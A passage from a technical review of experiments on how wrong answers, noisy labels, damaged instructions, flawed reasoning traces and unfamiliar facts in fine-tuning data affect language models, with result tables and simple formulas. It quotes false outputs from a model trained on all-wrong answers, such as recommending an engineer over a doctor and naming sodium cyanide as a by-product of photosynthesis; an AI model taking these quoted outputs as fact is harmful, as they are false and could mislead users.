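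Cho set the error rate by choosing which of the two answers to include for each question. He trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 models for five epochs at each of five error rates. To raise the rate, Cho kept the existing false answers and added new ones, so chance differences in which examples were false had little effect on the comparison. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the average over all the tests.

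| False answers in the training data | LLaMA 1, MMLU | LLaMA 2, MMLU | LLaMA 1, all tests | LLaMA 2, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.7% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| 0% | 53.0% | 57.5% | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| 75% | 39.4% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| 100% | 26.5% | 19.7% | 48.0% | 45.7% |

LLaMA 2 lost 8 points on MMLU as the error rate rose from zero to 75%, then almost 30 more as it rose from 75% to 100%. There are no results in between, so the steep decline could begin anywhere in that range. LLaMA 1 declined more evenly.

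The score at a 75% error rate is surprisingly high. When questions have four options and the errors are spread evenly, demonstrations at this rate no longer favour the right answer, though some FACO questions have more or fewer options. LLaMA 2 still scored nearly twice as high as random guessing would. It must have learned most of what it knew in pretraining, and training on thousands of false answers did not erase that knowledge.

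### Scores below the level of guessing

A model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, the same as random guessing. Because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, such a model is very unlikely to score below 24%. A model that scores 19.7% is choosing the right option less often than chance, which it can do only if something in it still distinguishes the right option from the others.

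A rough calculation suggests how often this happened. Assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses, and let $k$ be the share of answers it knows. Its normal score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

The version of LLaMA 2 trained on correct answers scored 57.5%, which puts $k$, the share of questions it knew, at about 43%. If that model rejected every right answer it knew and guessed on the other questions, it would score $(1-k)/4$, or about 14%. The actual score of 19.7% is about halfway between 14% and the 25% expected from guessing on every question. The model would score about this much if it rejected the right answer to half of the questions it knew and guessed on the rest.

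This happens because the right option never appears when every answer is false, which makes the examples informative again. A model that can recognise the right option can reduce its loss by giving that option a low probability. This rule works in any subject, and LLaMA 2 applied it to subjects that FACO does not cover. Asked whom to visit when sick, it chose an engineer over a doctor and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. It also named sodium cyanide as the by-product of photosynthesis. Cho describes this as intentional lying, but learning to avoid right answers would be enough to explain the results.

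A model can also score below chance by failing to choose any of the options. Cho does not report how often this happened, but the model names a valid option in every published example.

Cho concludes that more capable models are more sensitive to false data, since LLaMA 2 fell further than LLaMA 1. This is true when 100% of the training answers are wrong, where avoiding the right answer depends on knowing it. With up to 75% wrong answers, however, LLaMA 2 lost less on MMLU than LLaMA 1 (8 points against 14). Two models, apparently trained once at each error rate, are too few to establish whether more capable models are more sensitive.

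The damage also varied greatly between tests. After fine-tuning on only false answers, LLaMA 2 lost 53 points on a test about combining concepts, but less than one point on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and only half a point on predicting a passage's last word. FACO consists largely of multiple-choice questions, so the model may have learned a bad way of answering them while continuing ordinary text as before. The average over all the tests fell by 11 points, which greatly understates the harm to question answering.

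Average accuracy fell steadily over the five epochs only when every training answer was false.

### Error rates closer to those in real datasets

Most audits that checked the correctness of recent data found 10–15% of answers wrong, well below FACO's lowest non-zero rate. In the comparison by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, which is closer to this range, about 8% of the answers were faulty, and correcting them raised the model's score by only 0.2 points.

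Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained for thirty epochs, but they used batches of 1,024 examples, so each epoch had only about seven updates and the whole run had about 200. That may have been too few to memorise the 585 wrong answers, which may be one reason the errors had so little effect. Their measure, ROUGE-L, can also miss some mistakes, because it scores how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference. They report no repeated runs, so a difference of 0.2 points could be chance.

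Khan and Misri found a similarly small effect when 10% of the labels were wrong. They fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's request. A language model generated the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri replaced some labels at random. In one run, they replaced each of these with the wrong label that models trained on correct labels most often confused with it.

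| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, easily confused | 79.4% | −7.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 10% result runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so a small loss is still possible.

Wrong labels also cancel some of the benefit of correct ones. Khan and Misri estimate that training on the full dataset with 20% random errors worked about as well as training on 1,100 correctly labelled examples, even though the dataset contained 2,270 correct examples and 548 wrong ones. When the errors involved easily confused labels, the equivalent was only about 455 correct examples. These estimates are rough because they depend on a fitted curve and one run for each type of error.

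*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for wrong labels in a pool of examples that a model consults when making a decision. At a 30% error rate, random labels lowered performance by 3.9 points, and labels easily confused with the correct ones lowered it by 7.0. Deleting examples did less harm than giving them wrong labels.

Pretraining gave Laya some protection against wrong labels. A simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences, trained on the same labels, lost 19.5 points when 40% of them were randomly wrong, more than twice as many as Laya lost. Laya had already learned a good deal about language in pretraining, whereas the classifier learned only from the labelled examples.

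To find out which type of error is more realistic, Khan and Misri had a second language model label the 1,065 test items. Its labels differed from the recorded ones on 3.5% of them. On 33 of these items, the two models' labels were different options from a list. The second model's label was the easily confused option in 16 of those cases, compared with about nine expected by chance. Errors in model-generated labels may therefore do more harm than random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate would reduce performance by 0.1 points if the errors were random and by 1.3 points if they were all of the easily confused type.

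None of these experiments establishes an error rate that is safe in general. Random errors in simple labels seem to do little harm at a rate of around 10%, as theory predicts when correct answers clearly outnumber wrong ones. Performance can start to fall at a lower error rate when the errors share a pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) tested six types of error in worked solutions and found that, for all six, performance fell steadily as the share of faulty data rose.

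### Wrong answers compared with faulty prompts

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares wrong answers with two kinds of mistake in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned three models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate from English to French. To create wrong answers, they flipped the review labels and replaced the answers in the other two tasks with unrelated ones. In separate datasets, they left the answers unchanged and added typing errors to about 10% of the words in a prompt, or grammatical errors to about 15%.

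The table shows accuracy for reviews and, for questions, how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, scored from 0 to 100. The last two columns are for datasets in which 40% of the prompts had errors.

| Model and task | No errors | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reviews | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
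| Qwen2-0.5B, reviews | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, reviews | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, questions | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, questions | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Mistakes in the prompt made little difference, but wrong answers could be very damaging. With 40% of its training labels wrong, Qwen2 was only slightly better than chance at judging reviews. Translation suffered less, with Qwen2's score falling only from 44.8 to 42.7 when 40% of the French sentences were unrelated to the English ones, possibly because unrelated sentences have no pattern for a model to learn.

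The review results may exaggerate the effect of ordinary errors. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the researchers flipped the labels that had the most influence on the model, but 82.3% when they flipped labels at random. If they also chose Qwen2's labels by influence, the test that led to its near-collapse was harsher than random mistakes would be.

Llama-2's results are harder to interpret, because its score on questions fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but was 73.9 with 40%. More errors are unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably reflects variation between runs. The researchers checked this for reviews by repeating the training with 40% wrong labels and three other random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. The three models scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, while models trained on correct labels with the same seeds all scored between 94.0% and 94.5%.

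A single run at 40% could therefore suggest either no harm or a complete collapse. The 27.2% score is well below the 50% expected from guessing, but it does not prove that Llama-2 had learned to reverse the labels, because the model had to write out a label and any other text counted as wrong. Before fine-tuning, it scored 1.1% on the same test, presumably because it seldom wrote a label.

### When the instruction makes little sense

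Errors in prompts matter less than errors in answers, partly because the loss covers only the answer, so the model does not learn to write the prompt's errors. The rest of the example may also make the task clear. If an instruction to shorten a paragraph has its words in the wrong order, the paragraph and its shortened version still show what to do.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested the effect of damaged instructions on newer and larger models. They combined three datasets into 122,806 demonstrations and damaged up to 100% of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. They left the answers intact, along with any passage or question that followed the instruction. Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6% on MMLU after training with every instruction damaged, and 78.1% after training on the originals. On school mathematics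 problems, it scored 82.0% with the damaged instructions and 82.3% with the originals.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a dataset in which all the words of the instructions had been shuffled. It scored 58.0% in mathematics, compared with 56.0% after training on the original instructions. Each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, so this is not good evidence that shuffling helps, but it shows no sign of serious harm.

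These tests may miss some kinds of damage. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3% on MMLU both before and after training on the original instructions. Since good instructions didn't change its score, the test could hardly detect that the model had learned less from bad ones. A test of how well the models follow unusual requests would reveal more.

Damage to the prompt can still be serious when it removes information that the answer depends on. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on corrupted inputs in a controlled task. At a corruption rate of 50%, the model kept 99.7% accuracy on clean inputs and handled corrupted ones much better than before. Accuracy on clean inputs fell to 92.2% at a rate of 70% and to 60.0% at 90%. An article that a script has cut short is a similar case, because the model cannot restore a missing paragraph from context.

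Das and colleagues used more varied data. They took 10,000 examples each from Super-NaturalInstructions, Dolly and AlpacaDataCleaned and made half of the answers wrong. A script swapped answers such as "True" and "False" and replaced numbers with random ones, while GPT-4 rewrote longer answers to make them incorrect. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on each set and tested it on 1,000 examples from another collection.

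The model trained on the corrupted Super-NaturalInstructions did worse than the one trained on the uncorrupted version. Das and colleagues discuss only this one of the three comparisons. Answers in that dataset are often a single label, so one change makes the whole answer wrong, whereas a long answer from Dolly can become false while keeping most of its words. The study scored answers by their similarity to a reference answer, and such scores may not reflect that kind of error.

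### Learning from a weaker model

Random errors don't imitate a weak teacher's mistakes well, because those mistakes are systematic. For example, a weak teacher might consistently take sarcastic reviews literally. A student could learn systematic mistakes like this as easily as it learns the correct answers.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far this happens. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker ones. A student at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. If $a$ stands for accuracy, this part is

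$$\frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If, in a hypothetical case, the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. It has avoided some of the teacher's errors, but its accuracy is still 15 points lower than it would be with correct labels.

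A likely reason is that pretraining has already taught the strong model much of what it needs for the task, so it can pick up the correct rule more easily than the pattern in the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a way to express the benefit mathematically, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

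The misfit measures how far the student's answers differ from the teacher's labels. In a simplified example, if the teacher's error is 30%, the misfit is 15% and $\epsilon$ is 3%, the student's error is at most 30% − 15% + 3% = 18%. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have no misfit, so the formula would not guarantee any improvement. It also guarantees none if $\epsilon$ is as large as the misfit.

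In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed theoretically how large the benefit can be and when it ends, using simplified two-layer networks. In favourable conditions, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. In other conditions, the improvement is smaller or absent.

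*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) also studies small networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. Networks similarly learn common patterns before memorising exceptions. The result suggests that extra epochs could make a student copy more of its teacher's mistakes.

These results apply most directly to developers who train a new model on old datasets whose answers came from weaker models. Developers also often use a teacher stronger than the student. The student then has less knowledge to counteract the teacher's errors, although a stronger teacher should make fewer of them.

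### Newer models and the choice of test

Most of these error-rate experiments used models that are small or several years old. Newer models contain more knowledge, which could make false answers affect them less, but few published studies have tested them at a range of error rates.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports much greater harm than the studies of smaller models would suggest. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. It found that technical performance and safety dropped sharply with only 10% incorrect data, and that models became extremely unreliable once less than half of the data was correct.

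The drop is relative to the original GPT-4o, so part of it may come from fine-tuning itself. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on text containing a false claim about a capital city. The model's MMLU score fell by 4.39 points, but training on truthful text lowered the score nearly as much. The misinformed model scored only 0.31 points below the truthfully trained one, a difference that could easily be chance.

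The false claim may have had an effect despite the small difference, because a test of 14,042 questions is unlikely to show whether a model has learned one false fact. Researchers also need to ask the model about the subject of that claim.

Limits on answer length can reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics. When answers were limited to 192 tokens, the original models often ran out of space before reaching a result, while the fine-tuned models gave short answers and scored higher. With a limit of 768 tokens, the original models could finish their reasoning and scored higher than the fine-tuned ones.

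Multiple-choice tests can also miss errors that users would see. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) sorted false answers in four subjects by how wrong they were and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each group. On new questions, the probabilities the model gave to listed options still separated the true answer from the false one. But when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, they were about as wrong as the answers in its training data.

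This differs from the result for LLaMA 2, which did very badly on multiple-choice questions after training on false answers. But FACO consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, so its false answers taught the model how to respond to that format. Assistants mostly write free-form answers, both in their demonstrations and for their users. A developer who tests an assistant only with multiple-choice questions could find its knowledge intact and still release a model that gives users false answers.

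## Experiments with flawed reasoning steps

Most of the wrong answers in these experiments were short, such as a label or an option with a brief explanation. Demonstrations for reasoning models also include a trace, the working before the answer, which can be thousands of words long. A trace may contain an error that the next line corrects, or it may reach the correct answer through a false step. Experiments in mathematics suggest that some of these faults do much more harm than others, and that the harm also depends on the model's ability before training.

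### Wrong digits and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on reasoning traces that they had damaged in different ways. The original traces were 4,618 correct solutions to hard maths problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model also from Alibaba. They trained one copy instead on about as many QwQ traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy on four competition maths tests.

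| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

In the last three versions, each trace still ended with a correct written solution, because the team altered only the thinking before it.

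Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. By structure they mean how each step follows from earlier ones, including the points where a result is checked or a dead end is abandoned. The trained models' answers support this conclusion. A model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. A model trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

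Deleting steps also taught the model to write less, which may explain part of that loss. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a related fault, where demonstrations have answers but no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on such chemistry data stopped a reasoning model from producing any valid reasoning on the task. Two methods that excluded part of the text from the training loss kept the share of valid reasoning at 62% and 54%.

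The contrast between structure and content is less clear when fewer steps are altered. When Li and colleagues altered only a third of the steps, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as with wrong final answers. Content also mattered a great deal when every digit was random, and the theory of random errors can explain why accuracy collapsed. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so with 70% of digits replaced, the right digit still appears in 37% of places and each wrong one in only 7%. A model that picks the most likely digit would still write the right one. With every digit replaced, all ten are equally common, so the right digit is no longer the most likely.

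Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Most of the 3.2-point loss from wrong final answers comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where the model solved nine of the 30 problems instead of twelve. On MATH500, a test with 500 problems, the loss was only 0.6 points. Replacing all the steps lowered the MATH500 score by 12.2 points, which is far too much to be due to chance.

### Adding and removing wrong solutions

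In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) tested datasets in which only some solutions were wrong. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Base on solutions that a much larger Llama model had written for about 6,500 competition problems, and set the error rate at 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%. With at least 256,000 solutions, accuracy fell little or not at all at error rates up to 20%. In a second experiment they paired correct solutions with unrelated questions, which does not teach a consistent wrong method, and the model still did well when 40% of the pairs were mismatched.

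The size of the dataset may explain much of this tolerance. The 256,000 solutions average about 39 per problem, so at a 20% error rate an average problem has about 31 right solutions and eight wrong ones. The share of wrong solutions would be higher for hard problems, which the teacher gets wrong more often.

Removing flawed reasoning made no clear difference either. In this test all the solutions reached the right answer, and four automatic filters discarded the 6–12% whose reasoning looked faulty. Accuracy was 43.6% without filtering and between 43.0% and 43.8% with it. The filters were imprecise, and only about 60% of the 20 discarded solutions the team read actually had faulty reasoning. *EntroCoT* (2026), however, reports that removing solutions with wrong steps and right answers raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.71%. This may be because its filter, which splits each trace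 into segments and assesses them, finds more of the errors, or because its datasets contained more errors.

Checking final answers is simpler than checking steps, but it may not help. An early version of the OpenThoughts dataset left out wrong maths answers. For the third version, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested whether leaving them out was worthwhile. They generated 63,200 maths solutions with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the solutions that passed.

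| Solutions used | Average of eight tests | Maths tests only |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| 31,600 chosen at random | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| 31,600 that a GPT model had verified | 40.0 | 61.4 |

Verification lowered the maths score by 3.4 points compared with random selection, more than twice the standard error of the difference. This may be because verification removes more solutions to hard problems. In a separate test, maths results had improved when questions were chosen because they drew long answers, and such questions tend to be harder. Guha and colleagues also tried filters for code and science, and found none good enough to justify the smaller dataset.

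### What a wrong final answer hides

A wrong final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on three sets of solutions to competition problems. The model scored 17% after training on correct solutions written by people, 19% after training on a larger Gemma model's reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers, and 23% after training on that larger model's traces that ended in correct answers. Each figure is the best test score from its training run, so all three are somewhat inflated.

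Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons why the wrong-answer traces beat the human solutions. First, text from a related model is closer to what the student would write, which may make it easier to learn from. When the larger model reworded the human solutions, the score rose from 17% to 20%. Second, wrong-answer traces can consist mostly of good steps. The team read ten traces of each kind and found only minor problems in six of the wrong-answer traces, but fundamental flaws in four of the correct-answer ones. One of these four counted the same choices of school courses more than once and still arrived at the right total.

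The team then generated solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. When these made up a quarter of the data and correct-answer traces made up the rest, the score fell from 23% to 18%. When the model was fine-tuned only on flawed solutions, it scored 8%, below the 12% it had scored before fine-tuning. Evidently, the model could learn from a failed attempt only if it contained useful steps.

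The position of an error also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* used OLMo-2-1B, a weak one-billion-parameter model, and school maths problems. The researchers changed one equation in a solution, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated the later steps to match. After training on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. When every training solution contained an error, the average was 13.8%, below the 22% that the original model had solved in a single attempt.

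Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, presumably because they affect more of the later steps. Chandra and colleagues report that Havrilla and Iyer found a similar pattern in 2024. Havrilla and Iyer's models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were very sensitive to errors that corrupted all the later steps.

Demonstrations with correct working but a wrong final answer harmed OLMo most, and those with wrong working but a correct answer harmed it least. This is partly because the test graded only the final answer, but an answer that contradicts the working may also teach a model to ignore the result of its working. The QwQ traces with wrong answers probably had few such contradictions, since a model's answer usually follows from its reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong.

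### False steps on the way to a right answer

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that false steps can do serious harm even when every solution reaches the right answer. They fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then trained new copies on the fine-tuned models' own solutions to the same problems, keeping only those with correct answers. This worked about as well as doubling the number of problems. But as they added more of these solutions for each problem, the gains levelled off, and on school maths the results got worse.

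The team suspected that undetected false steps in the training solutions were hurting performance, and tested this by adding more of them. They collected steps after which the model usually reached a wrong answer, and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written them, and it often produced more steps of this kind.

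Setlur and colleagues attribute the harm to causal confusion, in which a model learns a false link between two things that occur together. Suppose a solution includes the sum of two irrelevant prices, which is never used, and then continues correctly. SFT trains the model to predict each step from everything before it, so the model may learn to base the correct next step on the useless sum. On a new problem, it may write a similar sum and use it.

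The inserted steps were mistakes the model was already prone to make, so they were more systematic than random digits. This may also explain the large difference Toshniwal and colleagues found between teachers. For each problem, both teachers supplied the same number of solutions, all with correct final answers. The student scored 37.9% after learning from the large Llama model and 30.1% after learning from its own base model. A preliminary analysis suggested that the weaker teacher had more often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

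A wrong solution can still be useful if the training method identifies where it goes wrong. Setlur and colleagues located the first step from which the model rarely recovered, then used a form of preference tuning to train the model to avoid it. This helped as much as having eight times as much model-generated data. Comparing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did not produce a similar gain.

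### Mistakes followed by a correction

In the solutions that Setlur and colleagues altered, nothing marked the inserted steps as wrong. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of correcting errors immediately. They trained language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Before each step in a solution, a program could insert a wrong step, followed by a marker that cancelled it.

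A model trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy on the hardest problems in one set. Accuracy rose to 94% when a program inserted errors into the training solutions with a probability of one half. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the second saw fewer problems. Excluding the wrong steps from the loss was generally unnecessary.

The models seldom copied the mistakes. When the probability of an error was 20%, the trained model cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. The errors were random, and correct steps outnumbered them.

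Teaching a model to correct its mistakes is harder in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When Ye and colleagues started from a model pretrained only on error-free solutions, LoRA training on corrected mistakes brought no significant improvement. Training all the weights worked, but took about as much data as the original pretraining. Li and colleagues, however, used LoRA and only 7,000 traces to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to check its work and backtrack. Qwen's pretraining data probably included examples of people correcting themselves, whereas the pretraining data for Ye's models contained no corrections.

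These results suggest that developers should not discard every trace that contains a false step, because doing so would also remove the examples in which a later step corrects the mistake.

### Why a capable model may tolerate more errors

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH500. It can't have learned much mathematics from 4,618 traces, but its answers on that test grew from an average of about 700 tokens to about 4,000, with frequent checks and changes of approach. Wrong digits in the demonstrations hardly interfere with learning this way of working, but shuffling the steps does, because it separates the checks from the work they are meant to check.

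A weaker model also has to learn content. Chandra and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Before training, their three small models solved none of the puzzles unless the prompt included examples. Training on traces with correct answers raised the share solved to 34–38%, compared with 16–21% for traces with wrong answers.

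Even correct traces may not help a model if the task is much too hard for it. Li and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on long correct traces improved its performance on olympiad problems only slightly. Before this training, the model solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts at each.

Ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B was weak at competition maths and still improved after training on wrong-answer traces. The closest direct test compares Gemma-2-2B with the nine-billion-parameter version. Correct-answer traces beat wrong-answer ones by four points in the smaller model and by two in the larger. The smaller gap in the larger model is consistent with ability playing a part, but two points is only ten problems out of 500. A better test would train strong and weak models on the same traces, over a wide range of error rates.

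### Why factual questions are different

Nearly all these experiments use problems that a model can solve by working from the prompt. If a trace gives 7 × 8 as 54, the error conflicts with what the model has learned about multiplication. A question about Australian health insurance, however, does not contain the information needed to determine whether students can join Medicare, so if the model has not learned the rule elsewhere, the demonstration may be its only source.

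A developer who took "structure matters more than content" as general advice might therefore keep a well-organised answer that considers the visa rules, includes a check and wrongly concludes that students qualify after 12 months. The model could learn both the careful manner and the false rule. The error would also be harder to outweigh with correct examples, because a particular fact may appear in only one or two demonstrations.

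This can happen to a capable model too. The model in *Knowingly Wrong* wrote false answers although it could still recognise the true ones, and it was only slightly smaller than the model Li and colleagues used.

Many practical questions combine facts with reasoning. To work out a child's dose of a medicine, a model multiplies the dose per kilogram by the child's weight. It may learn to do this reliably even if the demonstrations occasionally get the multiplication wrong. But if they consistently give the wrong dose per kilogram, the model can do every calculation correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose.

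## Experiments with correct facts the model did not know

Correct demonstrations can also do harm if they contain facts the model did not know, such as the year a village library opened. After training on hundreds of these demonstrations, a model may name a year for any library, even one it has no information about.

This could happen because the model cannot infer the demonstrated years from the prompt or its pretraining, but fine-tuning still lowers the loss by making those years more probable. Until the model has memorised each date, the rule that best fits all the examples is to name a plausible year.

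Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.5 to answering "I don't know" and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 100 plausible years. The correct year then has a probability of 0.005 and a loss of $-\ln 0.005 \approx 5.3$. If the model instead spreads all its probability evenly over the same 100 years, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The loss falls because the model has learned to answer with a year, even though it has learned no facts about any library.

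### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on such facts affects PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short questions about people, places and creative works, with answers from the public database Wikidata.

To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with four example questions and answers in the prompt, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four levels of knowledge.

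| Level | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? |

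About a third of the questions were unknown. The sorting seems to have worked, because even after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model could know. But an invented birthplace for a famous person would contradict what the model had already learned, so the experiment would partly measure the effect of changing a fact instead of adding one.

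Every training set had 6,142 questions and the same mix of question types, and only the share of unknown facts varied. The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, by which time it reproduced every training answer. They also tested a version chosen by early stopping, which meant taking the model from the epoch where it scored highest on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the models had to rely on knowledge from pretraining.

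### How learning unknown facts lowers accuracy

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a few of the unknown ones. Its test accuracy fell as it learned the remaining unknown facts. The table shows the results for training sets that each contained facts from a single level.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
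|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning only on unknown facts, all with correct answers, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before.

A training set with more unknown facts has fewer known ones, which could also explain a drop in accuracy. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from the mixed datasets and trained on what was left. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the smaller sets were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the share of unknown facts removed. Unknown facts therefore reduce accuracy once the model learns them, but have little effect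 before that.

The relationship was close to linear. If $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

By this formula, a model that learns every unknown fact in a dataset where half the facts are unknown to it loses about 4 percentage points of accuracy. In the experiment, accuracy with that dataset fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

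Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven types of question that did not appear in the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the types that did. Learning where unfamiliar places are located, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

Early stopping would avoid most of this harm, much as it limits the memorisation of wrong labels. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well for an assistant that learns many tasks at once, because the best stopping point can differ between tasks. Developers could instead remove unknown facts, but they should not keep only the highly known ones. The model trained on "maybe known" facts did best overall, partly because it answered 69.9% of other "maybe known" questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on highly known facts.

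*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinated more when every fact of one type was new to them, and that this had a larger effect than the share of new facts in the whole dataset. Adding a few known facts late in training substantially reduced the hallucinations.

### What a model says when it does not know

Gekhman and colleagues measured how often answers were wrong, but not what determines the content of a wrong answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model learns a "blind guess" from the unfamiliar questions in its training data and gives it when a new question is unfamiliar. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those unfamiliar examples.

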